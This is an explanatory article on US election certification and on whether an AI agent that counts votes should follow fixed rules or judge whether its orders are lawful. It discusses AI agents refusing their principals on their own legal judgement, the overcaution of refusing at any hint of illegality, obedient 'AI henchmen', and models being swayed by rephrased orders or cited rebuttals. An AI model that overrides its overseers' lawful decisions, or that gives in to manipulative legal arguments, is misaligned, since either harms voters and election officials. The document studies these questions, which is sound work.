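# Lawful-Seeming Attempts to Overturn Elections and the Use of AI in Election Administration

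## How votes become an official result, and where election offices use AI

Some attempts to overturn an election take the form of legal argument. The people behind them produce a lawyer's memo, a vote of an election board, a new official rule or a demand for an audit, and ask the officials who count and certify votes to act on it. American officials received many such requests after the 2020 presidential election, which Donald Trump lost to Joe Biden. The pressure did not end there. Protect Democracy, in *Election Certification Processes and Guardrails* (2026), counts dozens of local officials who have since refused, or threatened to refuse, to certify a result. (Protect Democracy is an advocacy group that opposes such refusals.)

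An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions in computer systems. Here, an election agent is an AI agent whose task is part of counting, certifying or auditing votes. Its principal is the person or body it acts for, which would usually be a county board or the official who runs the election office. If election offices come to use such agents, somebody will eventually send one an instruction like those officials received in 2020, and the agent will have to respond. No public report describes an AI agent that certifies elections today. The evidence therefore concerns people and procedures, and any claim about what an election agent should do is an argument from that evidence.

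### From ballots to a certified result

Counties run most American elections, though in some states towns and cities do. Election staff feed paper ballots through scanners, which read and count the marks. According to the Campaign Legal Center (2021), when a mail ballot is too damaged to scan, two officials typically copy the voter's choices onto a clean ballot, label the original and the copy, and keep the original so that others can check the copy against it. The Election Assistance Commission (2021), the federal agency that advises election offices, recommends that throughout the day poll workers compare the number of voters who have checked in with the number of ballots cast. It also recommends that staff confirm on election night that they have uploaded the memory card from every machine.

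The totals that appear on election night are unofficial, even when a website shows every precinct reporting. After election day and before certification, officials check and total the returns in a process called the canvass. The Election Assistance Commission's *Canvassing & Certifying an Election* lists many canvass tasks. Officials reconcile ballots with voters, decide what a voter meant by an unclear mark, and decide whether to count provisional ballots, which people cast when poll workers cannot confirm their eligibility on the day. They also check the chain of custody, the record of who held ballots or equipment at each moment. The canvass therefore requires judgement, and a board that rejects an ineligible person's provisional ballot is doing its job. But these are decisions about particular ballots under rules set before the election. Most states also require an audit of whether the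 equipment counted correctly, though the timing varies by state.

Certification is the formal act by which a board or official declares the canvassed totals to be the official result. At local level, the certifier may be a board or a single official such as an auditor or clerk; at state level, it may be the secretary of state, the governor, a board, an appointed director or the legislature, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Election Results, Canvass, and Certification* (2026). The deadlines are short. For the election of 3 November 2026, Georgia's counties had to certify by 5 p.m. the following Monday, under the statute quoted in Protect Democracy's *Georgia Election Certification Processes and Guardrails* (2026). Michigan's county boards had to finish the canvass by 17 November, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Michigan Election Certification Processes and Guardrails*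 (2026). Local certification completes the process for purely local races, but in larger races the county sends its certified returns to state officials, who add up the figures from every county in a state canvass and certify the winner.

State statutes generally provide that officials "shall" certify by the deadline. Courts mostly read that word as creating a ministerial duty, which the law requires an official to perform once stated conditions are met, with no discretion to refuse. If an official refuses, the usual remedy is mandamus, a court order to perform a legal duty. State election officials and candidates in the affected race can generally ask for one, and in some states any voter can too. If an official defied the order, rules in many states would let the court appoint someone else to certify. Protect Democracy notes that officials under such orders have so far promptly obeyed.

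### Where disputes are meant to go

A losing candidate does not have to accept the first total. A recount is a second count of the same ballots. Depending on the state, a candidate or a voter can request one, a judge can order one, or a narrow margin can trigger one automatically. Some states allow time for recounts in their certification schedules. New Hampshire does not certify at the state level until the deadline for recounts has passed, and West Virginia gives its counties 30 days from the end of a recount to certify.

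A recount checks the vote count but does not normally address complaints that ineligible people voted or that officials broke the rules. Those complaints usually require an election contest, a statutory lawsuit that asks a court to correct or annul a result. Some states have an administrative stage before the courts. Jefferson Griffin, a candidate for the North Carolina Supreme Court in 2024, filed six categories of protest with county election boards two weeks after the vote. The State Board of Elections ruled against him on one of the categories in December. He then filed a *Notice of Appeal and Verified Petition for Judicial Review*, asking a court to reverse that ruling and withhold the certificate of election in the meantime. Whatever the merits of his protests, he took them to bodies with legal power to hear them, where his opponents could respond.

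### The further steps for president

A vote for president is legally a vote for a slate of electors, so a presidential election continues after the states certify their results. The governor signs a certificate of ascertainment, which names the state's electors and records the popular vote. The electors then meet in their own states in December, vote, and send signed certificates of their votes to Congress. On 6 January the House and Senate meet together, members acting as tellers read out each state's votes, and the vice president, who normally presides, announces the result. The Electoral Count Reform Act (ECRA) sets this timetable. The 2022 law rewrote how states certify electoral votes and how Congress counts them. In the 2024 election, the governors' deadline was 11 December and the electors met on 17 December, according to the National Archives.

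According to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint Session of Congress for Counting Electoral Votes for President* (2024), the states certify the presidential election, and on 6 January Congress verifies and counts what they have sent. The report corrects the common statement that Congress "certifies" the election. A presidential candidate with a federal claim about a governor's certificate can take it to a panel of three federal judges, and from there directly to the Supreme Court. An uncorrected error in a county's total passes into the state's total and then into the governor's certificate.

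### What AI does in election offices now

Most local election officials do not report using AI. In a Brennan Center survey of 834 of them in January and February 2026, 16 percent said they used it in their work, twice the share of the year before (*Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support*, 2026). The most common uses were routine, such as drafting press releases and social media posts or making graphics. A larger share, 46 percent, wanted guidance from government agencies on AI in election administration, up from 31 percent in 2024.

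*AI in Action*, published by the Election Assistance Commission in March 2026, presents five case studies from real election offices. Staff used AI to plan a year of social media posts, assign poll workers to shifts, forecast turnout, transcribe meetings and write training material. None of these tasks involves handling ballots, but one meeting transcript still contained inappropriate words that nobody had spoken. The Commission tells offices to have a person review every output and to avoid starting with "legal determinations" or "mission-critical processes". It does not forbid offices from using AI for such work later, and it does not say what would justify doing so.

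Ohio's secretary of state, Frank LaRose, has given election officials in all 88 counties a reference assistant called EVA (Elections Virtual Assistant), according to an announcement in the Highland County Press, *LaRose announces today his office has trained and deployed...*. EVA answers questions using only the state's 524-page election manual and its election calendar. Limiting the sources addresses a weakness of general chatbots that Kris Warner, West Virginia's secretary of state, described in ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026). A voter who asks about Harrison County without naming the state may get the rules for a Harrison County in another state.

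EVA answers county officials' questions, such as how to conduct a post-election audit. It is not an election agent, because it does not carry out the work itself. Ohio's slides, which the National Association of Secretaries of State published as *EVA*, describe the tool as "Not legal advice, not decision-making" and require a person to verify its answers. LaRose's office sends officials who need legal advice to the county prosecutor. The office's announcement calls EVA extremely accurate in testing but gives no error rate. EVA would still be an obvious tool for a clerk to consult after receiving a strange order, and a manual is unlikely to cover a newly invented legal theory.

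Software comes closest to deciding whether a vote counts when it checks signatures on mail ballots. Many states require staff to compare the signature on the return envelope with the voter's signature on file. *Bleary-eyed U.S. election officials turn to signature-verifying software...* (Dave and Sullivan, 2020) reported a Reuters survey that found at least 29 counties planned to use signature-checking software in that year's presidential election. In Washoe County, Nevada, the software may accept a signature but may not reject one, according to the Washoe County Registrar of Voters' *Automatic Signature Verification*. Staff review any signature the software does not accept, and at least two of them must doubt it before the county asks the voter to confirm it. Each day a bipartisan team also checks at least 1 percent of the signatures that the software accepted. If the team rejects even one,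 the county must immediately take the equipment out of use and notify the state.

North Carolina tested similar software in ten counties on mail ballots from its March 2024 primary. Karen Brinson Bell, then executive director of the State Board of Elections, set out the method in *Numbered Memo 2024-04* (2024). The software first compared the two signatures, at a sensitivity the State Board chose. The check ended if the software found a match; otherwise, the county board compared the signatures by eye in an open meeting and voted. The pilot was only for evaluation and did not affect whether any ballot counted.

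The State Board's staff told the North Carolina General Assembly that its first search found no vendor that could meet all the requirements. The scanners arrived in June, months after the primary. Carolina Public Press, citing the Board's report to the legislature, reported that the software failed to match 239 of 2,235 signatures, nearly 11 percent. Only six of those also failed human review. In Rowan County, the software flagged 24 of 308 signatures, and staff cleared all but one. The voters concerned had an average age of 67, and their handwriting had become shakier. The software also had difficulty comparing ink signatures with those made on electronic pads at motor vehicle offices. The project cost more than $450,000.

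On these figures, a county that rejected every signature the software flagged would have turned away about one mail voter in ten, nearly all of them wrongly. Some of the 233 signatures that the board cleared may still have been doubtful, however, because the board could reject a signature only if it found, beyond a reasonable doubt, several obvious differences from every signature on file. Nobody checked the signatures that the software accepted, so the pilot could show how often the software flagged a genuine signature but not how often it accepted a forgery, which is the error that Washoe's daily sample is meant to catch. People make mistakes too. Herndon, Oskooii and Rios, in *Bureaucratic Bias or Voter-Side Factors?*, cite research suggesting that more than 80 percent of the signatures that election offices reject are genuine.

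Someone has to choose how strict signature-checking software is, and that choice can determine what it finds. ProPublica reported in mid-2026 that the FBI had explored using AI to check signatures on tens of thousands of 2020 ballot envelopes it had seized in Fulton County, Georgia. An FBI technology specialist said the results would depend on the threshold for evidence of fraud, and that "It's up to the builder of the system to define the guidelines." The FBI is not an election office, and it is unclear whether the work went ahead. But a strict enough threshold would flag thousands of signatures as suspect in an ordinary set of envelopes, and the list would look like a technical result.

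An opinion writer for Common Dreams stated in mid-2026 that "AI is not yet counting votes", and no news report appears to contradict this. News reports also don't appear to describe any election office that lets AI decide what unclear ballot marks mean or carry out an audit. Small local trials could easily escape notice, so the lack of reports doesn't prove that none exist.

### An invented test case

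In an invented case, a county has canvassed 60,000 votes in a two-candidate race, and the winner leads by 900, with 30,450 votes to 29,550. The county uses an election agent to collect the precinct returns, produce the totals and prepare the certificate for the board to sign. Three days before the deadline, the board's majority tells the agent to leave out a group of precincts that favoured the winner by 1,400 votes, which would turn the 900-vote lead into a 500-vote loss. The majority has no court order, but it attaches a supporting memo from a lawyer. The memo rests on a novel legal theory, meaning one that no court has accepted and that departs from how officials and courts have applied the law.

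The board has dropped every voter in the missing precincts together, instead of ruling on particular ballots as it would in a canvass. Much about the instruction still looks regular, because it comes from the agent's own principal, by majority vote, with a lawyer's reasoning behind it, and the agent could carry it out with one small change to a list of precincts. The losing candidate could still seek a recount or bring a contest without the agent's help. If the agent complies and the board signs, the voters in the missing precincts, or the candidate they preferred, will have to go to court to get their votes back.

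The agent could apply its counting rules as written and include every precinct, regardless of the memo. It could judge for itself, from the memo, whether the order is lawful. It could take the order to the official legally responsible for the count and follow the decisions of that official and the courts. The county could also have kept AI out of the count, in which case the order would have gone to a clerk.

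## The view that an election agent should only apply fixed rules

An agent built on this view would treat the count as arithmetic and record-keeping. It would follow a procedure that officials wrote and published before the election, with no step for weighing legal arguments.

Election law gives this view some support because it already keeps many legal questions away from the people who total votes. According to Protect Democracy, a Georgia court held in 1899 that local election officials "were not selected for their knowledge of law" and so could not rule on the validity of returns. Arizona's election manual, also quoted by Protect Democracy, bars county boards from changing totals or delaying certification without express statutory authority or a court order. If a canvasser should not decide such questions, it is hard to see why the canvasser's software should. Complaints can still be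 raised in an election contest. Georgia Code's *Section 21-2-493* (2024), the canvass statute, requires a county to certify a corrected return if a contest changes the result.

Fixed rules also allow testing. "Rules as code", the practice of writing legal rules in a form that a computer can run, goes back at least to 1986, when researchers turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that New Zealand began a government programme in 2018 and that France's public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law. Dutch citizens and businesses use executable models of a planning law, which *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) takes as its benchmark. An election office could do the same with its canvass rules and publish them with a set of test cases, such as a missing memory card. Both parties could run the tests in September,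 before anyone knew which candidate a rule would help. If every county in a state ran the same program, they would all treat the same discrepancy the same way.

The agent resists persuasion only if ordinary program code makes the decisions. A language model that read the statute afresh each time could also read the lawyer's memo and be swayed by it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of frontier models' errors on legal rules with exceptions, argues for encoding statutory rules formally. In a sensible design, the AI would collect returns, chase missing paperwork and suggest explanations for discrepancies, while fixed code did the checking and adding.

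### The procedure

The core of such an agent fits in five steps:

1. Check that every precinct on the official list has reported and that staff have read every memory card. If anything is missing, ask for it and do not produce a final total.
2. In each precinct, compare the number of ballots counted with the number of voters who checked in.
3. Where the numbers differ, ask staff to look for the cause. Correct any error they can document, and log whatever difference remains.
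4. Add the votes from every precinct.
5. Send the board the totals, the log and a certificate to sign by the legal deadline.

Most of this follows existing practice. The Election Assistance Commission's *Guide to the Canvass* recommends comparing voters and ballots precinct by precinct, because a countywide total can hide a problem such as voters receiving the wrong ballot. The Texas Secretary of State (2024) tells staff who find a discrepancy to stop and try to resolve it before the central count ends. The comparison varies by state, however. Colorado's canvass boards check that no more ballots were counted than cast, and Boulder County's *2021 Coordinated Election Canvass Board Meeting* (2021) notes that they do this for the county as a whole.

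### A precinct with three ballots too many

Suppose one precinct in the invented county has 412 check-ins and 415 ballots. Step 2 produces a difference of three, and staff look for the cause. A poll worker may have forgotten to record three voters. Three people from the next precinct may have received the wrong ballots, in which case that precinct should be three ballots short. The scanner's total may include test ballots. The News-Bulletin's *2025 local election canvass completed; discrepancy discovered* (2025) reports that staff in Valencia County, New Mexico, found more ballots than the state's system showed while preparing the November 2025 canvass, and traced the difference to a high-speed counting machine and its deck of 122 test ballots.

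If staff find nothing, the agent logs three unexplained extra ballots, counts all 415 and continues. Ballots are secret, so nobody can identify the three extra ones, and rejecting the whole precinct would discard 412 votes to remove three. The discrepancy can't change this result, because the winner leads by 900 and would still lead by 897 if all three extra ballots were invalid votes for the winner. Withholding the certificate would delay the result for the whole county. The losing candidate can still use the log in a recount or a contest.

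Differences of this size are routine. Fulton County's *Reconciliation Report November 5 2024 General Election* (2024) lists hundreds of precincts, many of them off by a few ballots. Precinct 10D had 406 ballots and 403 voters, although the county took the number of voters from its later records of who received credit for voting, which can differ from the check-ins. Georgia gives counties until 30 days after certification to file this report. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Clark County says it found over 1,600 uncounted mail ballots* reports that officials in Clark County, Nevada, found 195 discrepancies among 1,033,285 ballots in one election. In 109 of them, a voter had walked away from the machine before casting a ballot. Michigan Election Law's *Board of county canvassers; disclosure of out-of-balance precincts* (2018) requires county canvassers to disclose how many precincts they could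 not reconcile.

Some states require more than logging the excess ballots and carrying on. Minnesota Statutes' *Ballots; Number to Be Counted* (2025) requires an election judge to draw out the excess "without looking" if a box still holds too many ballots after other checks, and nobody counts the ballots drawn. Wisconsin has a similar rule, called a drawdown. Georgia requires an investigation before the county records any votes from a precinct with an excess. If the precinct used paper ballots, the county's election superintendent may exclude its entire vote. An agent would need to follow its own state's rule, and in some states three surplus ballots would mean removing three votes.

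Three ballots can also decide a close race. Wisconsin Watch (2024) describes a tied county board race in St. Croix County that Scottie Ard won when her name was drawn. A recount then found three more ballots than voters in the district and three fewer than voters in another. The state elections commission thought three voters had probably received the wrong ballots, and advised against a drawdown. The board held one anyway and removed three ballots, two of them for Ard, which made her opponent the winner. The courts reversed the drawdown because the board had drawn from the whole district instead of only the wards with too many ballots. A useful log would therefore show the margin beside each unresolved difference. The agent could still finish its work on time, and the candidates would know when a difference was worth contesting.

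### Gaps in the rules

*One Vote, Several Parliaments* (Coppola, 2026) uses the Italian electoral law to show how much a statute can leave open. The law distributes seats among 27 constituencies, and leftover seats go to the parties with the largest remainders, except parties that already have all the seats they won nationally. Whether a party has reached that limit can depend on the order in which officials process the constituencies, which the law does not specify. Coppola ran the law as code on the votes from the 2022 election. When he processed one constituency at a time, 1,000 random orders produced 560 different outcomes. In 29 percent of the orders, one or two seats were left that no rule in the text could assign. Italian officials use another reading of the law, which avoids the problem of order. Four of the people it sends to parliament differ from those elected under the one-at-a-time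 reading when constituencies are processed in the order of the officials' own worksheets.

Adding up a two-candidate race in an American county leaves no such room. The gaps appear earlier, when officials decide which ballots are valid and what to do about a mismatch. Coppola's work also partly supports writing rules as code, since each clause looks clear until somebody runs the whole procedure. But whoever writes the program has to fill the gaps, and programmers fill them differently. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders separately encoded the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. None of their rules matched exactly, and only 3 percent matched under a looser comparison of meaning. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that coders in such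 work diverged unless they first agreed on key terms. A state would therefore need to settle what "ballot cast" and "reported" mean before anyone wrote code.

Having an AI model write the code does not remove the problem. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compared how eight frontier models encoded a provision on biometric data. Four treated an exception as covering any law-enforcement use, while the other four also required the data to have been lawfully acquired.

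A strict program can also do harm when the rule is clear. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) warns that automated compliance could give force to rules that officials seldom enforce, and that designers must decide whether software should follow a law's wording or its purpose. In Wisconsin's 2020 recount, for example, canvassers removed 36 ballots at random in the town of Westport because some absentee envelopes lacked an address or signature. The deputy clerk, who had approved one of those envelopes, asked the canvassers not to discard a vote over the omission, but they did. An agent that only applied fixed rules would discard a vote over such an omission every time unless its designers had written an exception.

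### Wrong inputs and wrong code

The reconciliation step counts ballots without checking whom they are for. If a misconfigured scanner swapped the two candidates' votes, the precinct would still show 415 ballots, and every step of the procedure would run normally. Only a check against the paper would reveal the error. Votes that never arrive are even harder to detect. In New South Wales, a fault in an online voting system stopped some people from voting in local elections, a problem that a perfect count of the votes received would not have fixed. The number of missing votes exceeded the margin in three contests. iTnews' *Court orders re-vote in three NSW councils after iVote glitch* reported that a judge voided those results at the electoral commission's own request.

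An earlier case in the same state weakens the claim that testing and the courts will catch mistakes. In *An analysis of New South Wales electronic vote counting*, Conway, Blom and colleagues (2016) found an error in the official software that counted the 2012 council elections. According to Coppola, the legislation was ambiguous about one step in transferring votes, and the certified software followed a defective reading of it. The count involved random sampling, so nobody can be sure what result a correct count would have produced. But Vanessa Teague, one of the researchers, told The Area News that without the bug a losing candidate in Griffith would have had a 91 percent chance of being elected. The commission corrected the software and apologised, but the deadline for challenging the result, three months after the election, had already passed.

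Legal theories can also affect the result of a fixed rule through its inputs. Wisconsin's drawdown is about as mechanical as an election rule can be. Officials subtract the number of valid voters from the number of ballots and remove the difference at random. In 2020 Trump's lawyers asked for a drawdown of some 220,000 absentee ballots in two heavily Democratic counties, enough to give him the state. They could do this without disputing the subtraction, because their theory concerned which voters had cast their ballots lawfully, and so how many to subtract. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the request 4–3 because Trump had waited until after the election to challenge procedures that were in place well before it.

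### Who can change the rules

The most serious objection is that a mechanical agent carries out whatever its current rules require. Anyone who can edit those rules can control the result without persuading the agent. Lawful bodies can also make unlawful rules. In 2025, Georgia's Supreme Court struck down a rule that would have let officials delay certification for an undefined "inquiry". An agent loaded with that rule would have applied it until the court's decision.

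Freezing the rules before the election, including the list of precincts, would stop people who have seen the results from changing the rules to alter the outcome. It would not fix a bad rule adopted earlier, and it would have preserved the New South Wales error. Officials would also have to choose the right version of the law to freeze. Georgia amended its canvass statute twice in 2024, and both changes took effect on 1 July, four months before the presidential election.

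Some late corrections will be necessary, so the system could allow changes, but only with a court order or the approval of several keyholders. Election offices already require more than one person's approval for some tasks. The Election Assistance Commission's guide, for example, calls for two signatures, preferably from different parties, on some custody records. For software, a county might give keys to one board member from each party, the county clerk and a state election official, and require three of the four. A board majority from one party could not then change the rules alone. If a change needs *k* of *n* keys, any *n* − *k* + 1 keyholders can block it, so two people could block a change in this county. If all four keys were required, one person could stop the correction of a real error just before the deadline. The keyholders could also agree to something unlawful, or a new majority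 could replace them. If the system relies on a court order instead, somebody has to confirm that the order is genuine, still in force and covers the change requested.

A public log of every change and discrepancy would let candidates and reporters see an improper edit quickly, but only if somebody read it would it help, and only if they got to court in time. People who wanted to cast doubt on a sound result could also use the log, since a list of several hundred small mismatches looks alarming to anyone who does not know they are normal. Short explanations beside each entry, like those in Fulton County's report, would help a little.

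### The test case

In the invented county, an agent with fixed rules would give the board's memo no weight. The precincts are on the official list and have reported, so the agent would include them and prepare a certificate with the canvassed totals. It would record the board's request in the log. The board's majority could still refuse to sign, and would then face a court like any other board.

If the board could edit the precinct list, however, it could remove the precincts, and the same agent would report the other candidate as the winner. The agent would find no missing returns because those precincts would no longer be on the list. Nearly all the protection comes from control over the list, and the county could get the same protection from an ordinary spreadsheet that the board could not edit.

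Georgia's power to exclude a paper-ballot precinct is harder to handle with fixed rules. A board there might point to the precinct with 412 check-ins and 415 ballots and say that the statute gives it discretion to exclude it. Fixed code cannot exercise discretion, but it could require what the statute requires, which is an actual excess in each excluded precinct and a completed investigation. This would probably block an order to drop a whole group of precincts at once. For the one precinct that met the conditions, the agent would have to either accept the board's decision or ignore a power that the law grants. Whoever wrote the rules would have to make that legal judgement in advance.

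## The view that an election agent should judge whether its instructions are lawful

A language model can read an order nobody foresaw, compare it with the statute and past rulings, and judge whether it is lawful, whereas fixed code can only apply rules written in advance. On this view, an election agent should use that ability and refuse any order that would break the law, even one from its own principal.

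*Law-Following AI* (2025), a Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, makes the most developed case for such agents. It argues that in high-stakes settings such as government, an AI agent should be loyal to its principal only within the law. Much of the earlier scholarship assumed that programmers would have to translate a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think models now read legal texts well enough for developers to design agents that follow a broad set of laws as written, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Applying this to a county canvass is an extension of their argument.

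### Why design matters more for an agent than for a clerk

A clerk who falsifies a vote total at the board's request takes a personal risk. As O'Keefe and colleagues point out, federal law makes it a crime for officials to wilfully deprive people of their constitutional rights, and victims can sue state and local officials for damages. Immunity rules protect many officials, and governments often pay the damages for them, but the threat of prosecution still gives a subordinate a reason to refuse. An AI agent cannot go to prison, and if it cares only about serving its principal, its one reason to obey the law is to keep the principal out of trouble. That reason disappears when the principal is unlikely to face consequences. O'Keefe and colleagues call such an agent an "AI henchman".

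They illustrate the problem with an example set in a prison. A warden forges a doctor's note so that the pharmacy withholds a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Today the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay, even if it is immune from being sued directly. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner would have nobody to sue. The law does not treat the agent as a person, the medical staff are not liable because the agent deceived them, and the state keeps its immunity.

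O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that a leader who wants to hold power unlawfully needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate. Some of them may refuse, and replacing them with obedient agents would remove that obstacle. On a smaller scale, an order to drop precincts from a county's total would today usually pass through several employees, any of whom could object or call a reporter, whereas an agent could carry it out alone.

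The argument about punishment has less force when the agent only drafts the certificate, because a prosecutor can still charge the board members who sign it. It has more force for work that nobody signs, such as deciding which returns go into a spreadsheet. At the workshop whose proceedings Lawfare published, participants disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain companies that use AI agents. Few disputed that the threat of liability would restrain a government's AI agents less than its human agents. The proceedings therefore group designing agents to follow the law with other tools that stop officials before they act, such as injunctions, oaths and rules that disqualify people from office.

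The same proceedings give several reasons for making the agent follow the law rather than a broader idea of what is good for democracy. Elected legislatures make laws, so legal limits have a legitimacy that a company's moral principles lack. Law also comes from a short list of recognised sources, is usually more precise than moral advice, and has procedures for settling disagreements. The last reason matters most in an election, because both sides may sincerely believe they are defending democracy. If an agent refuses an order because of a particular section of the canvass statute, the board can ask a judge whether the agent has read it correctly, but no court could settle a disagreement about which outcome would be better for the country.

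### Reasoning about the law or predicting a court

Such an agent needs a way to decide what the law is when people disagree about it. O'Keefe and colleagues consider two methods and find serious faults in both.

The agent could rely on its own reasoning, reading the relevant statutes and cases and acting on the interpretation it found most convincing. But it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and an agent ready to act on them could destabilise the legal order. It might also find that the law does not settle the question. This method is particularly weak in an election because lawyers who write a novel legal theory try to make it convincing to a careful reader, and an agent that acts on the most convincing argument could be persuaded by it.

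The other method is to predict what a court would decide. O'Keefe and colleagues find this more appealing because it ties the agent's judgment to people with recognised authority to interpret the law. It also deals well with novel legal theories, since an agent could find a memo's argument clever and still predict, from decades of contrary rulings, that no judge would accept it.

Prediction fails where no court is likely to hear the question, which O'Keefe and colleagues note is true of many rules that bind the executive branch. This is less of a problem in election law, because candidates sue often and judges hear their cases quickly. But many decisions in a canvass never reach a judge, particularly when the margin is too wide for them to change the result.

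The agent's prediction must also leave out bribes or threats to the judge, the agent's own ability to hide evidence, and the chance of a presidential pardon. These might let it correctly predict that a judge would rule for the board or that its principal would escape punishment, but they don't make the conduct lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to the problem federal judges face when they must apply state law that the state's courts have left unclear. The federal judge predicts how the state's highest court would rule, but it would be improper to base that prediction on a swing justice's willingness to take bribes.

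The list of exclusions needs to be longer for elections, because courts often decide election cases without settling the legal question. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling on Trump's drawdown request, for example, rested mainly on his delay, so it gave little guidance on whether officials had handled most of the disputed ballots lawfully. The New South Wales counting error came to light too late for a challenge, so an agent asking only "would a court overturn this?" could have answered no despite the error. A better question for an election agent is whether a court would hold the instruction lawful if somebody brought the case in time and the judges decided it on the merits.

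The agent would also need a threshold for how likely an action must be to break the law before it refuses. O'Keefe and colleagues do not think an agent should avoid every action that might be unlawful, partly because it can be hard to predict how a law applies to particular facts. An agent that refused whenever it saw a small chance of illegality would halt a canvass, since somebody can always think of an argument against counting a disputed ballot.

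### One ruling for every agent

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that if every law-following agent adjusts its behaviour when a court interprets a law, a single federal district judge could redirect all of them at once. Even an honest judge can be wrong or hold unusual views, and a system of identical agents would spread the mistake much further than a human bureaucracy would. Judges would also face more pressure, because a favourable ruling would be worth much more.

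Their remedy is to send disputes about the law governing these agents first to a panel of district judges drawn at random from around the country. A litigant could not choose a sympathetic judge, and the other judges could outvote one with odd views. They cite as precedent certain election cases that Congress has sent to three-judge panels because the decisions need unusually wide public acceptance.

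The remedy fits county elections poorly. Most questions about a canvass concern state law, on which the state's supreme court has the last word. A panel of federal judges from elsewhere would have no special authority over it. A state could set up its own random panels, but it would have to do so before the election, and the panels would have to rule within a few days. The danger is also smaller than in the national case, since a ruling on Michigan's canvass statute should not change what agents do in Arizona. But within one state, a mistaken ruling the week after an election could change the work of every county that used an agent.

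### What Anthropic and OpenAI have told their models

A county would probably build its agent on a model from a large AI company, which would already have trained the model to refuse some orders. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. It tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and adds, "This is true even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, quotes that sentence and describes the constitution as the most sophisticated document of its kind from any company.

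Anthropic's reasoning is close to that of O'Keefe and colleagues. Past seizures of power needed many people, who could refuse to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to serve as a similar check. To judge legitimacy, it directs Claude to consider whether people widely recognise the process as fair, whether the power stays subject to meaningful checks, and whether those involved act openly. These tests give mixed results for a board that drops precincts. The process is unfair to the voters, but the board has acted by open vote and a court could still undo the result. Anthropic's absolute prohibition on helping with power grabs covers only extreme cases, and a single county race would fall well short, so Claude would have to use judgement.

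OpenAI has taken a more hierarchical approach. Its *Model Spec* (2025), the October version of its public description of how its models should behave, gives each instruction a level of authority. The highest level includes rules against breaking the law, and no customer can override them. If two top-level rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. OpenAI also promised not to allow uses of its models that erode "participation in civic processes". Instructions from an application's developer rank below OpenAI's own rules, and the user's instructions rank below the developer's. Text in an attachment has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some. A model would therefore treat a lawyer's memo attached to an order as information and would not have to obey it.

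Under this ranking, if a private vendor built the election agent and the county board only used it, the vendor's instructions would outrank the board's. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the current version keeps the same basic arrangement, in which developers direct applications and users work within the developers' limits. A county could avoid this problem by writing the developer-level instructions itself, or by requiring the vendor to publish them.

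OpenAI issued the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions do not address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. For an election agent, someone would have to specify whose intent counts, because the board majority, the state legislature and the voters may all want different things. OpenAI's earlier *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for keeping a model's own judgement in check. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of the social good, it would end up "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A duty to follow the law partly avoids that objection, because legislatures and courts would supply the standard.

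In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar in philosophy and practice to the old one. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so a model does not learn from them what to do in difficult cases. A model should obviously refuse a stranger who asks it to forge returns, but it is harder to judge an instruction that its own principal has approved by majority vote and supported with a legal memo.

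These documents also describe how the companies want their models to behave, which can differ from how the models actually behave. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version of its Model Spec that its models did not yet fully reflect the document.

Companies can also change the rules quickly. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz says the US Constitution draws its strength partly from being hard to amend. He thinks it is far too early for Anthropic to make its own document that rigid, because the current text is at best a second draft. That may be sensible for Anthropic, but it is awkward for an election office. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists changes to the Model Spec on 18 August and 29 October 2026, the second five days before the general election. OpenAI then released new models to developers on 17 November, the day by which Michigan's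 county boards had to finish their canvass. None of these changes concerned vote counting, and a county could insist on keeping one model version from before the election until after certification, but it would need to put that in the contract.

### How reliably models reason about law

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decided an appeal in a fictional war crimes case. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges had done roughly the reverse. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to behave more like the judges, but failed.

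An election office might prefer the model's behaviour, since a canvass should not depend on sympathy for a candidate. But the result is a reason for caution about the prediction method, because a model that reasons strictly from precedent may predict human judges' decisions poorly. GPT-4o is also an old model, and its successors are much more capable.

The wording of a question can affect a model's legal judgment as much as the law does. Purushothama and colleagues, in *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), asked models whether a legal text covered a described situation, then asked again in a different format. Changing the format alone could lead a model to a very different conclusion, and the models' answers matched people's only weakly to moderately. If an agent's judgment shifted this way during a canvass, the board could rephrase an order until the agent accepted it. An office could test for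 this by giving the agent the same order in many forms and calling a lawyer if any of the answers disagreed.

An election agent would also have to withstand arguments with citations, such as a lawyer's memo, and the clearest evidence on this comes from outside law. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues asked three models mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers. In about 15 percent of cases, a model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and rebuttals with citations were the most likely to cause this. Newer models may resist such arguments better, and the experiment did not use statutes, so an election office would have to run its own version with memos written to mislead.

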